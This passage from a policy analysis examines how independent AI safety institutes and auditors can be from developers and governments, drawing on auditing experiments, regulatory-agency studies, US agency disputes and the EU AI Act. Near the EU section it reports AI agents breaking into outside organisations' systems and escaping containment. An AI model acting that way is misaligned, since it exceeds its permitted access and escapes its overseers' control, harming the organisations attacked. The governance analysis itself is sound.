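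The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Checking did take a lot of work. Scoring a single city took one person about a week, and a local scholar told the researchers that higher authorities had carried out only one large inspection in two years. The researchers found little sign in social media posts or news coverage that publication stirred up the public, though petitions to officials may have increased slightly. All 20 city officials they interviewed said that their superiors were pressing them to disclose more. But only 8 of the 20 had heard of the ratings, including just half of those in cities whose ratings were published, which counts against the theory that officials comply because the ratings might expose them. The researchers may not have reached the best-informed official in each city, and they describe their evidence on the mechanism as only indicative.

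Anderson and colleagues also interviewed seven local groups that used the same scoring method. One city sued the group that scored it, claiming that the score would undermine social stability. The provincial environmental bureau still encouraged the group to continue, as the model would predict, since the province also wants to know what its cities are doing. The government cancelled another group's plan to send thousands of volunteers to test rural drinking water. They add that the central government has shut down monitoring organisations that also criticised it, such as the Unirule Institute, a Chinese think tank.

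### Related studies

Two related studies had similar results to the Chinese ratings experiment. In a field experiment in Vietnam, which Anderson and colleagues cite, Malesky and Le (2018) found that publishing ratings of local governments improved how well they carried out reforms ordered by the central government. The 2035 Initiative's *Citizen monitoring in China improves local water quality* summarises a 2021 study by Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt. Buntaine and Zhang had also worked on the ratings experiment. The 2021 study measured pollution itself and found that private groups could help clean up badly polluted urban waterways by monitoring them and sharing the results with the local governments responsible. In all of these cases, the monitors helped carry out a policy the central government had already chosen.

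The Gujarat study has influenced discussions among regulators. 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the researchers promoted their findings within Indian government agencies and to the US Environmental Protection Agency. This shows official interest in the design but does not test it a second time.

### What carries over to AI

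In Gujarat, the same auditors became more honest when their clients could no longer choose or pay them. Of the Gujarat findings, this one seems most likely to apply to AI, because it has little to do with pollution. An AI auditor that wants repeat business from a developer has the same reason to be lenient, and losing one client would hurt more because there are so few developers. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets may have more reason to protect their reputations, but they think recent American experience shows that this is not enough without oversight. The accuracy payments resemble the "vigilant" incentive that Bova and colleagues recommend, because a careless auditor loses money if a second team discovers what it missed.

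Random assignment is harder to apply in a small, complicated industry. An auditor may need months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models, so reassigning auditors at random every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, for example when financial auditors must learn a client's books. But longer assignments would also give auditors and developers more time to become friendly.

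The experiment would also be difficult to repeat on AI developers. If researchers randomly chose three of six developers to have assigned auditors, there would be only 20 possible choices, so even the strongest result, with those three ahead of all the others, would happen by luck 1 time in 20. The 25 pairs of Chinese cities could be divided in more than 33 million ways. It might be better to experiment on the auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to test monitors by secretly changing something and seeing whether they report it. A government could give a model with a hidden flaw to several evaluators, some under contract to its developer and others paid from a central fund, and count how many in each group reported the flaw.

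Repeat measurements are possible for AI but would cover less of what matters. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks and compare the scores, but it can't check in the same way whether a developer's safeguards will be adequate for next year's models, because experts disagree about that and no instrument can settle it. If a government paid auditors for agreeing with a second team on such questions, it might just reward them for holding the conventional view. Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditors were coming and could have cleaned up for the day, much as developers might adjust a model to pass a test. The unannounced visits partly addressed this problem, but evaluators who test a model on its developer's computers can hardly make such visits.

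Honest reports may also change little if nobody acts on them. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because they had reason to fear closure, and the Chinese cities answered to superiors who could punish them. AI safety institutes generally have no such power. Better auditing would still tell governments and the public more about the risks, but the experiments give no reason to expect developers to behave much better without penalties. In an exploratory analysis from the Chinese study, cities where large firms dominated the local economy responded least to the ratings. The sample was too small for a firm conclusion, but the result is discouraging for the AI industry, which is made up of a few very large companies.

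The raters in the Chinese experiment worked mainly from public websites and information requests, so cities could not stop them by refusing access, an advantage most AI evaluators lack. An outside group could use the same method to rate whether AI developers publish the safety information that a law requires. It would learn little about the models, but neither a developer nor a minister could easily prevent the rating.

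Both studies provide much less evidence about independence from the state. The Gujarat auditors no longer depended on the plants, but the state still certified them and decided what to do with their reports. During the experiment, the researchers ran the lottery and handled the payments. If a government office took over both jobs for AI auditors, it would control their appointment and their pay. A truly random lottery would limit this power, since officials couldn't steer a critical auditor away from a favoured company. They might still remove that auditor from the eligibility list.

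The Chinese group was not part of any state agency and chose its own methods, but it judged cities by the central government's rules, and the environment ministry publicly welcomed this kind of work. Neither team randomly assigned some monitors to criticise the national government to see what would happen to them, and it's hard to imagine a government agreeing to such a study.

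## The record of auditors and agencies in other fields

Other fields have decades of experience with monitors that displease their governments. Many regulators, central banks and audit inspectors have some legal protection from politicians. Researchers measured how much freedom this protection gives them in practice and found less than one might expect.

### Legal protection and freedom in practice

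Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied 87 regulatory agencies in 17 Western European countries. They used each agency's statute to score its formal independence, including whether the head has a fixed term, when ministers can dismiss the head, and who controls the budget. Actual independence is harder to score, so they inferred it from the careers of 321 agency heads. They treated high turnover, and frent replacement of heads within six months of a change of government, as signs of political control. Turnover is one divided by the average number of years a head stays, so an average stay of five years gives 0.2.

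Formal and actual independence were almost uncorrelated (0.03) in a simple comparison. A relation appeared only after Hanretty and Koop controlled for the rule of law in each country and the number of political actors who can block a government's decisions. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence then went with an increase of about 0.2 in actual independence, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. A comparable increase in the rule of law, about the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice that effect. They calculated that for Greece's financial regulator to be as independent as Germany's, Greece would need Norway's level of respect for the law and nearly the strongest statute in the sample.

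Even this modest relation depends somewhat on the time window used. When Hanretty and Koop counted new heads within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of formal independence was no longer statistically significant by the usual standards. The simple correlation may be so low because governments that interfere a lot have the most need to formally promise not to.

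Politicians can also get around a protective statute by choosing an agency's head more carefully. Ennser-Jedenastik (2015), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, examined about 700 senior appointments in 16 Western European countries. The share of appointees with ties to a governing party was 14% at the agencies with the weakest legal protection and 35% at those with the strongest. The pattern held after he controlled for country differences and each agency's size and age. He argues that a minister who can't give a regulator orders has more reason to pick somebody who already agrees with the government.

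*Credibility vs. Control*, Ennser-Jedenastik's study of 300 heads of 100 agencies, found that strong legal independence protected heads with ties to the opposition from early removal. A statute may therefore protect a critic appointed by the last government while encouraging the present one to appoint an ally. The study also describes how Portugal's government overruled its energy regulator in 2006, capping a rise in network charges at 6% when the regulator had proposed up to 16%. The regulator's head resigned in protest, and the government dismissed him at once so that he couldn't appear before a parliamentary committee. Two weeks later it replaced him with a former junior minister from the same party's earlier governments.

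Central banks have had similar trouble, although economists have promoted their independence for decades. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) studied 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They used biographies, press coverage and a survey of 262 economists to judge how independent each new governor seemed. Legal reforms did not lead to more independent governors, even when the reforms dealt specifically with appointment and dismissal. Where a bank had gained the power to set monetary policy, reforms meant to insulate its governor were associated with more political appointments. The association was weaker when a country was joining the European Union or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, perhaps because outsiders were watching and could withhold membership or loans.

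The IMF working paper *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) found a similar pattern in more recent years. It classified 38% of 132 changes of governor since 2000 as politically motivated. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies, and was almost uncorrelated with legal independence. Governors replaced in politically motivated changes had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others.

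Legal protection can still be useful. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) found that competition authorities in 30 OECD countries did better work when they had more formal independence. But a fixed term would protect an AI institute's director only after the government had chosen one.

### Credit raters and audit inspectors

Private auditors avoid this problem because no minister appoints them, but someone has to pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose and paid the credit rating agency that graded those securities. An agency that gave a poor grade could lose the next job to a rival. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the mortgage securities that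 received this grade in 2006, 83% were later downgraded. Fees weren't the whole problem, because the agencies' models also gave too little weight to the possibility of a nationwide fall in house prices. But the agencies had much the same incentive as the pollution auditors in Gujarat before the experiment there.

Rating agencies grade governments as well. Standard & Poor's lowered the credit rating of the United States in August 2011, and in February 2013 the Justice Department sued the company over its mortgage ratings from before the crisis. The company called the lawsuit retaliation for the downgrade, but withdrew this claim in 2015, when it settled for almost $1.4 billion. Because the mortgage ratings had been poor, outsiders could not easily tell whether the lawsuit was justified or retaliatory. An AI auditor that had done careless work would be vulnerable to a similar lawsuit if it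 later criticised a government.

After accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is a private non-profit body, funded mostly by a levy on listed companies and brokers. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, approves its budget and appoints its members, and since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling it can dismiss those members at will.

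The board's inspections extend to foreign audit firms. More than 50 foreign jurisdictions complied, but China did not (The National Law Review). Audit firms there, including local affiliates of the four global accounting firms, argued that handing over their working papers would break Chinese law and might disclose state secrets (Conventus Law, *Agreement could resolve conflict over PCAOB inspection of auditors based in China*). These papers record the evidence behind an audit, and inspectors need them to check the auditor's conclusion.

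A 2013 memorandum between American and Chinese regulators changed little. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove companies from American stock exchanges if their government kept inspectors out for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies faced removal by August 2022, when China signed an agreement to give inspectors access to the audit papers. Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) lists its main terms. Inspectors could choose any audit, read the complete papers without redactions, interview the auditors and pass their findings to the SEC.

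The PCAOB's chair said this was complete access "on paper" and that the real test would be what happened in practice. The board therefore sent 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect two firms' audits of eight companies (The National Law Review, *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms*). The PCAOB reported that it chose the audits without Chinese input or advance notice, and that they covered state-owned companies and sensitive industries of the kind China had refused to open before. In December the board voted that it had full access. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* credits that access to the leverage Congress had given the board. Its first inspection reports, in May 2023, listed serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

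The inspectors' access may still have been incomplete. Jones Day notes that five state-owned companies had moved to leave American exchanges shortly before the agreement, and inspectors have no right to review a company's later audits once it has left. China may have agreed to share audit papers partly because some of the companies it most wanted to protect were leaving.

Governments could make the same secrecy argument about AI models, with some justification, since a test report might reveal how to misuse a model. In the audit dispute, China compromised after Congress threatened to cut Chinese companies off from the American investors they wanted. Few countries that want to test American AI models can make a comparable threat.

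In May 2025, three years after the agreement, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work into the SEC. Supporters said that the two bodies duplicated each other's work and that a merger would save money. Opponents warned that experienced inspectors would leave and that the United States might have to renegotiate access with foreign governments, including China's. The Senate dropped the proposal in June after its adviser on procedure, the parliamentarian, said it didn't qualify for the special budget process the bill was using.

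The board survived, but its chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. An SEC led by a Democratic appointee had removed an earlier chair in 2021, so both parties have used this power. The levy that gave the board a steady income did not protect its chairs from removal.

### Who should test AI models

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems to work out who should test and audit advanced AI. The systems, nearly all American, covered aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms and three kinds of cybersecurity. For each, they looked at whether public bodies or private firms designed the audits, collected the evidence and judged it.

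They found that public bodies did more of the work where an industry had a few large companies and where audits were "critical", which they define by four conditions:

- The audit uses sensitive information.
- Checking a company's claims is expensive.
- The risks are uncertain.
- A failure could seriously harm outsiders.

In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under state supervision. For less critical audits, Stein and colleagues give more weight to efficiency, meaning who already has the staff, skills and access to do them.

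They conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those in which testers can see some or all of a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit a developer's management and security and run tests that need only a model's answers, as long as a public body supervises them. They say large jurisdictions might need hundreds of public staff for this, and suggest funding it with a mix of public money and industry fees.

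Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they describe how industries arrange audits without measuring which arrangements work best. An industry may have public inspectors for historical reasons, or because a disaster made politicians act. Stein and colleagues also count public bodies among the most independent auditors. That is reasonable if the worry is influence from developers, but if the worry is influence from ministers, their advice would give the most sensitive tests to the auditors whom ministers can control most easily. Recent cases at several American agencies show how that control works.

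### Three American agencies

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces official employment figures, reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He said, without giving evidence, that the figures had been rigged to make him and the Republicans look bad. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and said that the commissioner does not collect the numbers and sees them only when staff have finished. Revisions can be large simply because many employers answer the bureau's survey late.

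McEntarfer had a four-year term, and the Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8, but neither prevented her dismissal. The Senate may have had more influence over her replacement. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the bureau, then withdrew the nomination in September, reportedly because too few Republican senators supported it. Meanwhile the bureau kept publishing bad news, and its next monthly report showed only 22,000 new jobs in August and a loss of jobs in June. Its fixed timetable and routine methods seem to have protected its figures, even though the commissioner's legal protections had failed.

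The second agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), withheld a single study that it had planned to publish in its weekly journal on 19 March 2026. The study found that, among healthy adults, the latest COVID-19 vaccine had cut emergency visits by 50% and hospital admissions by 55%. CIDRAP's *CDC blocks publication of report showing COVID vaccine efficacy* reports that the study had passed the agency's scientific review when the acting director, Jay Bhattacharya, delayed it. The agency cancelled publication the following month.

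Bhattacharya said he objected to the study's method, which compares vaccination rates among patients who tested positive for COVID-19 and patients who had similar symptoms but tested negative. A government spokesman called the review routine and said Bhattacharya wanted the most appropriate method (HealthDay, *CDC Pauses Release of COVID Vaccine Effectiveness Study*). Bhattacharya also complained that the journal had no outside peer reviewers, while former CDC officials defended its internal review (Cohen, 2026, *After pulling vaccine study, Bhattacharya criticizes long-running CDC publication*).

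Critics believed the CDC's chief blocked the study because of its result. Michelle Barron, who co-wrote the study, said the result did not suit the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who wanted to limit use of the vaccine. A spokeswoman for his department replied in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CDC's chief blocked a COVID vaccine study* (2026) that the CDC does not base scientific decisions on predetermined conclusions. The evidence favours the critics, though it can't prove a motive. The same journal had published a flu vaccine study using the same method only a week before, according to an earlier report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An official who thought the method unsound should have objected to both studies.

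Journalists obtained a summary of the study in the spring, and on 23 June the medical journal JAMA Network Open published the full paper with the method unchanged. The journal uses outside reviewers, which met one of Bhattacharya's complaints. It probably helped that Barron and other authors worked outside the CDC. An AI institute could similarly protect its findings by working with outside researchers who have the right to publish, but developers might then refuse to share confidential information.

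In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which had about 1,500 staff and studied the dangers of pollutants and chemicals, among other things. A new science office would sit inside the office of the agency's Administrator, Lee Zeldin, a political appointee. The EPA said that its wider reorganisation would save almost $750 million and that the new office would tie research more closely to the agency's legal duties and rule-making. Critics, including Democrats in Congress and many scientists, said the change would put research under political control and weaken the evidence for regulating industry.

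Courts and Congress did little to stop the closure. Ten days before the announcement, the Supreme Court had let the administration proceed with mass layoff plans that a lower court had blocked. Later that month, the Senate's spending committee told the EPA to halt the closure, but the agency carried on.

The EPA case is weaker evidence of retaliation than the other two, because no particular finding prompted it and governments often reorganise agencies for ordinary reasons. It may still have the most lasting effect, because studies don't get done if an agency loses the staff who would have begun them. In the other two cases, the bureau's staff could keep producing figures without McEntarfer, and the vaccine researchers could take their paper to another journal.

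### Conflicts that leave no record

All three cases became public because an agency announced something, a president acted openly or somebody talked to the press. Many officials presumably avoid such conflicts by softening a conclusion or dropping a study before anyone hears of it. Suppose two agencies each make ten unwelcome findings, and the first publishes eight while the second publishes one. If the government retaliates against half of the published findings, the first agency will have about four public conflicts and the second will have one at most. A newspaper reader would think the second agency got along better with its government, although it had withheld nine of its ten findings.

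Statistics have the same weakness. A head who stays for many years may be independent, or may simply do what ministers want. To address this, Hanretty and Koop checked the 26 heads in their data who had served at least 12 years. Eighteen led agencies where no change of government had brought a new head within six months, which they take as a sign that these heads weren't subservient. The biographies of the other eight gave no sign of subservience either. This is somewhat reassuring, but a cautious official could serve under several governments by never annoying any of them. Bolhuis and colleagues used news reports of friction to decide which changes of governor were political, so their count misses pressure that journalists never noticed.

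News coverage can also bias the record in the other direction, making retaliation look more common than it is, because journalists rarely report that a minister read an unwelcome finding and let it appear. To estimate how often governments interfere, a researcher would need a list of all an agency's findings, including unpublished ones. Fixed publication dates help a little, because outsiders can see when a report does not appear. The CDC had set a date for the vaccine study, and the labour bureau announces its dates long in advance. If an AI institute publishes only when it chooses to, the public has no missed date to notice.

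## What the legal texts give AI safety institutes

The regulators that Hanretty and Koop studied have statutes that cover who can dismiss their heads. Most AI safety institutes have no statute. Ministers usually created them by announcement or as units of an existing agency, and can rename, move or close them in the same way.

### Nine bodies compared

Unless an explicit rule prevents it, an institute's host organisation chooses its head and can withhold its reports. Most of the entries below on heads and publication are inferred from this default. The budgets for the EU, Singapore and Canada are early figures from Araujo and colleagues (2024).

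| Institute | Who appoints and removes the head | Who pays | What secures access to models | Who decides on publication | Own statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Department, and in practice the White House | Congress, $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements | The administration | No, though some members of Congress wanted one in 2026 |
| Britain | Cabinet Office | Government, £66 million a year | Voluntary agreements | The institute, under ministers | No |
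| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget, €46.5 million at the start | Legal powers | European Commission | Yes, the AI Act |
| Japan | A technology agency under the economy ministry | Government | Voluntary | Host agency | No |
| South Korea | A state research institute under the science ministry | Government | Voluntary for the institute | Host and ministry | Yes, the AI Basic Act |
| Singapore | A university | Government, $37 million in 2022 | Voluntary | University and government sponsor | No |
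| Canada | Industry ministry | Government, C$50 million | Voluntary | Ministry | No |
| France | Prime Minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | Budgets of the member bodies | Voluntary | The same two offices | No |
| India | Technology ministry | Government's IndiaAI programme | Voluntary | Ministry | No |

A statute does not necessarily protect an institute. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows but does not require the science minister to operate an AI safety institute, so the minister could presumably stop operating it. The Act also requires developers of the largest models to manage their risks and report to the minister, which gives the legal leverage to the minister rather than the institute.

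France did the most to avoid creating a new institution. In January 2025 it grouped several existing bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and a national computing research institute, under a common name without creating a new legal entity. A future government would therefore have little to abolish, but the group also has no separate legal status that it could defend.

Singapore and India rely partly on universities. Singapore designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute, and India announced a network of academic and other partners in January 2025. University researchers may find it easier than civil servants to publish something a minister dislikes, as the outside researchers on the American vaccine study did. But the government still pays for the work and can choose other partners next time.

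Japan's institute is less likely to face such a conflict. Araujo and colleagues report that it planned to use evaluations developed by other institutes and do no research and development itself, so it would have fewer findings of its own for a minister to suppress.

### Why the first institutes sit inside government

Britain put its institute in its science department, the United States in its national standards agency, and Japan in the technology agency listed in the table. Araujo and colleagues argue that being inside government gave the institutes authority, money and staff. It may also have let them see sensitive information from other agencies that a private evaluator couldn't get. The institutes attracted some leading researchers, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models with human feedback, who joined the American institute.

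Araujo and colleagues also think that being part of government tied the institutes' work to the public interest and may have made capture less likely than in an industry-led body. They wrote this in October 2024, when the institutes were less than a year old, and they hedged most of these claims. No country had set up a comparable private institute, so they had no baseline for measuring the gains. They said much less about interference by ministers than about capture by companies, but interference became the more obvious problem for the American institute in 2026.

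The institutes were attractive partly because they could be set up informally. A minister can set up a small team of experts in months, whereas a law takes much longer. Araujo and colleagues add that the institutes avoided duties, such as allocating budgets, that require elaborate procedures. But procedures also restrain ministers, so an institute founded without them has little formal protection when a minister wants to change its work.

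### An office with powers but no separate existence

The AI Act gives the EU AI Office access powers that the other institutes lack. The Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and test the models itself. It can then require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

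Legally, though, the AI Office is barely separate from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act defines the office as a function of the Commission and says that any reference to the office means the Commission. The head of the office has no protected term, and the Commission can reorganise the office. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the largest AI developers are based, and promotes Europe's own AI industry. A news item on the Commission's site describes the AI Office inviting European AI companies to present their products to a network of innovation centres. Having to promote some companies and police others may make it hard for the office to persuade either group that it is impartial.

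Article 68 of the Act adds some outside expertise through a scientific panel, which the Commission appointed in June 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel has up to 60 members, who serve for two years and can be reappointed. They must have no conflict of interest with AI providers, must declare their interests publicly, and may not seek or take instructions from anyone. The members chose their own chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

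These rules protect the panel better from developers than from the Commission, which selects the members and decides whether to renew their terms. A member who wants another two years has some reason not to annoy the Commission. The incentive is probably weak, since most members work at universities and don't depend on the panel for their income. The panel isn't fully independent of developers either. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which relies on developers for access to their models.

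The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert" in Article 90. It works as follows:

1. The panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's class of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.
2. A simple majority of the panel approves an alert, which must give the facts and the reasons. If all 60 members vote, that takes 31.
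3. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, after informing a board of representatives from the member states.

Under Article 90, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, the panel can raise an alert without the Commission's permission, but the Commission "may" act on it and doesn't have to. The Commission must inform the member states before it acts. It has no such duty under the article if it decides to do nothing, which is when an outside check would be most useful. The panel publishes its opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential business information, so it could still make a disagreement known.

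The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. A third of the members, or 20 of 60, must support the request, and the AI Office can refuse it.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check a developer's compliance with the Act if the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to run the evaluation. It can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. The British officials who asked for model weights in 2023 had no such power. But the experts work for the Commission, which decides whether to appoint them, what they should examine and what to do about the results.

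The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, and so far it has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set dealt with safety, security and outside evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

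The panel became involved after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. It held a special meeting on 9 October and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from both companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, says that the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The article mentions neither an alert nor an Article 92 evaluation, so the panel and the Commission had probably not used either tool by then.

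Even the Commission's authority to investigate these incidents is uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that this exemption covers an unreleased model, and the Commission could reply that a model attacking real companies was no longer confined to a test.

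None of this shows much about the panel's independence, because the Commission already wanted to investigate the incidents and the panel helped it. A harder test would be an alert about a model the Commission preferred to leave alone, perhaps because a trade agreement was at stake.

### What Congress can still protect

US legislators who wanted to protect an AI agency from the president would once have copied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and by law the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two of them anyway, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and one of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

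In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the restriction on the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the Court considers executive. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that Congress had relied on to create independent agencies.

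The majority also objected to independence itself. It argued that an agency free of the president is still subject to politics, because it becomes more subservient to Congress, and that voters can't tell whom to blame for its mistakes. This is a serious argument against an unaccountable AI regulator that could keep products off the market. It is weaker against a body that only tests models and publishes the results, since ministers and legislators can ignore those results.

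The ruling did not change the position of the existing American institute, whose head never had this protection. It limits which agency heads Congress could protect, depending on what their agencies do. The Court said that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and it mentioned an earlier case that treated "investigative and informative" powers as an aid to Congress. An institute that only tests and reports might fit that description, but an agency that licensed auditors or ordered developers to submit to tests almost certainly would not. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving an AI agency power over developers and protecting its head from the president. Even for an institute that only tests and reports, protection would be uncertain, because the Court did not decide the point and the present institute belongs to an executive department.

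On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, it refused, by five votes to four, to let Trump remove one of the bank's governors, Lisa Cook, while her lawsuit continued. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* explains that the Court based this on history, since the country's first national banks also operated independently of the president. The Court said that a governor is entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond, and that wanting a more congenial replacement isn't a sufficient reason for dismissal. An AI agency would benefit from the same protections, but it has no comparable history to justify them.

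Another open question is whether Congress can still restrict the removal of "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a department head. The director of an institute inside the Commerce Department might be one. The Court has twice allowed such restrictions for certain inferior officers, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) warns that the new ruling may have put those decisions in doubt.

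The Congressional Research Service also lists tools that Congress still has. Congress could require the Senate to confirm an agency's head, which gives senators some influence over who gets the job. For an agency led by several members, it could require a minimum number to be present before the agency acts, or require more than a bare majority so that the president's party couldn't decide alone. With such rules, the agency may act slowly or not at all. A president can also paralyse an agency that has a minimum attendance rule by dismissing enough members to leave it below the minimum. The National Labor Relations Board lost the power to decide cases this way in 2025.

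Rules of procedure look more promising for an institute whose main product is information. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general rules on how agencies work. Congress could probably require an institute to publish its test results by a fixed date, with exceptions for dangerous details. A president could still dismiss the director, but the successor would have the same duty to publish. An official who wanted to avoid a bad result could skip the test, so the law would also have to say which models the institute must test.

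Congress could also put a testing body in the legislative branch. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, works for Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head during a 15-year term. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress could not give that official executive powers. A similar AI body could run tests and publish the results but could not give developers orders, and it would depend on Congress for funding.

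Britain has no such constitutional obstacle. The government can't remove the head of the National Audit Office without a vote of both Houses of Parliament. Parliament could give the director of the AI Security Institute the same protection but has not done so.

### The international network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to create an international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its original members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

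The network gives members shared methods and joint tests, but it does not protect their institutes from their own governments. It rests on statements of intent rather than a treaty, and no member has promised not to interfere with its institute's head or reports. The United States helped found the network and later removed its institute's director. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the United States also withdrew from joint testing commitments, and that this left the network's coordinating role increasingly nominal.

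Outside pressure seems to have limited political appointments at central banks when governments stood to lose EU membership or loans. The network of AI safety institutes has nothing comparable to withhold, but it could at least copy the global alliance of national human rights institutions, which reviews its members' independence and downgrades those that fall short. A downgrade might embarrass a government that uses its institute to reassure the public, but probably not one that no longer cares about the institute.

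Joint testing could help indirectly, because one government would struggle to suppress a result that institutes in five countries had produced together. But most of the models worth testing are American, so the partners would still need American companies to cooperate.

### Rating the British institute

Rost also rated the British institute, along with four other arrangements for governing AI and one for governing nuclear materials. He took six requirements for legitimate authority from political theory and rated every arrangement strong, adequate, strained or failing on each requirement.

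| Requirement | Question in brief | Rating for Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do those affected get public reasons that they could reasonably accept? | Strained |
| Accountability | Can an independent forum get information, demand explanations and impose consequences? | Adequate |
| Corrigibility | Can an outside authority correct or halt the AI system? | Failing |
| Non-domination | Can those affected challenge decisions? | Strained |
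| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it works best? | Adequate |
| Institutional resilience | Can the arrangement withstand stress? | Strained |

The "failing" grade is easy to defend, because the institute can't compel access, order changes or block a release. It is harder to reconcile with Rost's rating of developers' voluntary safety commitments as only strained on the same requirement. He rates them that way because developers can correct their own models. But the requirement concerns outside authority, which these commitments don't provide, and developers in Britain can correct their models just as well. Rost acknowledges that a reviewer might rate the commitments as failing too, and by his own definition that would be the better rating.

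Rost's accountability rating looks too generous. He cites the institute's published reports, its open-source testing software and questions from a parliamentary committee. These mostly make the institute answerable to Parliament and do much less to hold developers accountable, since the institute often doesn't publish its results and can't punish a developer for bad ones. Rost also notes that if a developer refuses access before release, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. By his definitions, "strained" fits this evidence better. That change would leave Britain with five of six requirements strained or failing.

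Rost rates the EU's AI Act lower than the British institute on accountability, although the EU can fine developers and Britain can't. His reasons concern companies that assess their own high-risk products and countries that were late to appoint authorities. They have little to do with the AI Office's powers over advanced models, which began only in August 2026. The two ratings aren't really comparable, because one covers the whole Act and the other covers a single institute.

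The resilience rating has held up reasonably well. Rost cites the institute's lack of a legal basis and the political changes to its scope. The institute survived its move to the Cabinet Office, but the move confirms how exposed it was. Rost somewhat overstates the risk when he says that nothing would replace the institute if it failed, since private evaluators could do part of the work, though without the same access to government secrets.

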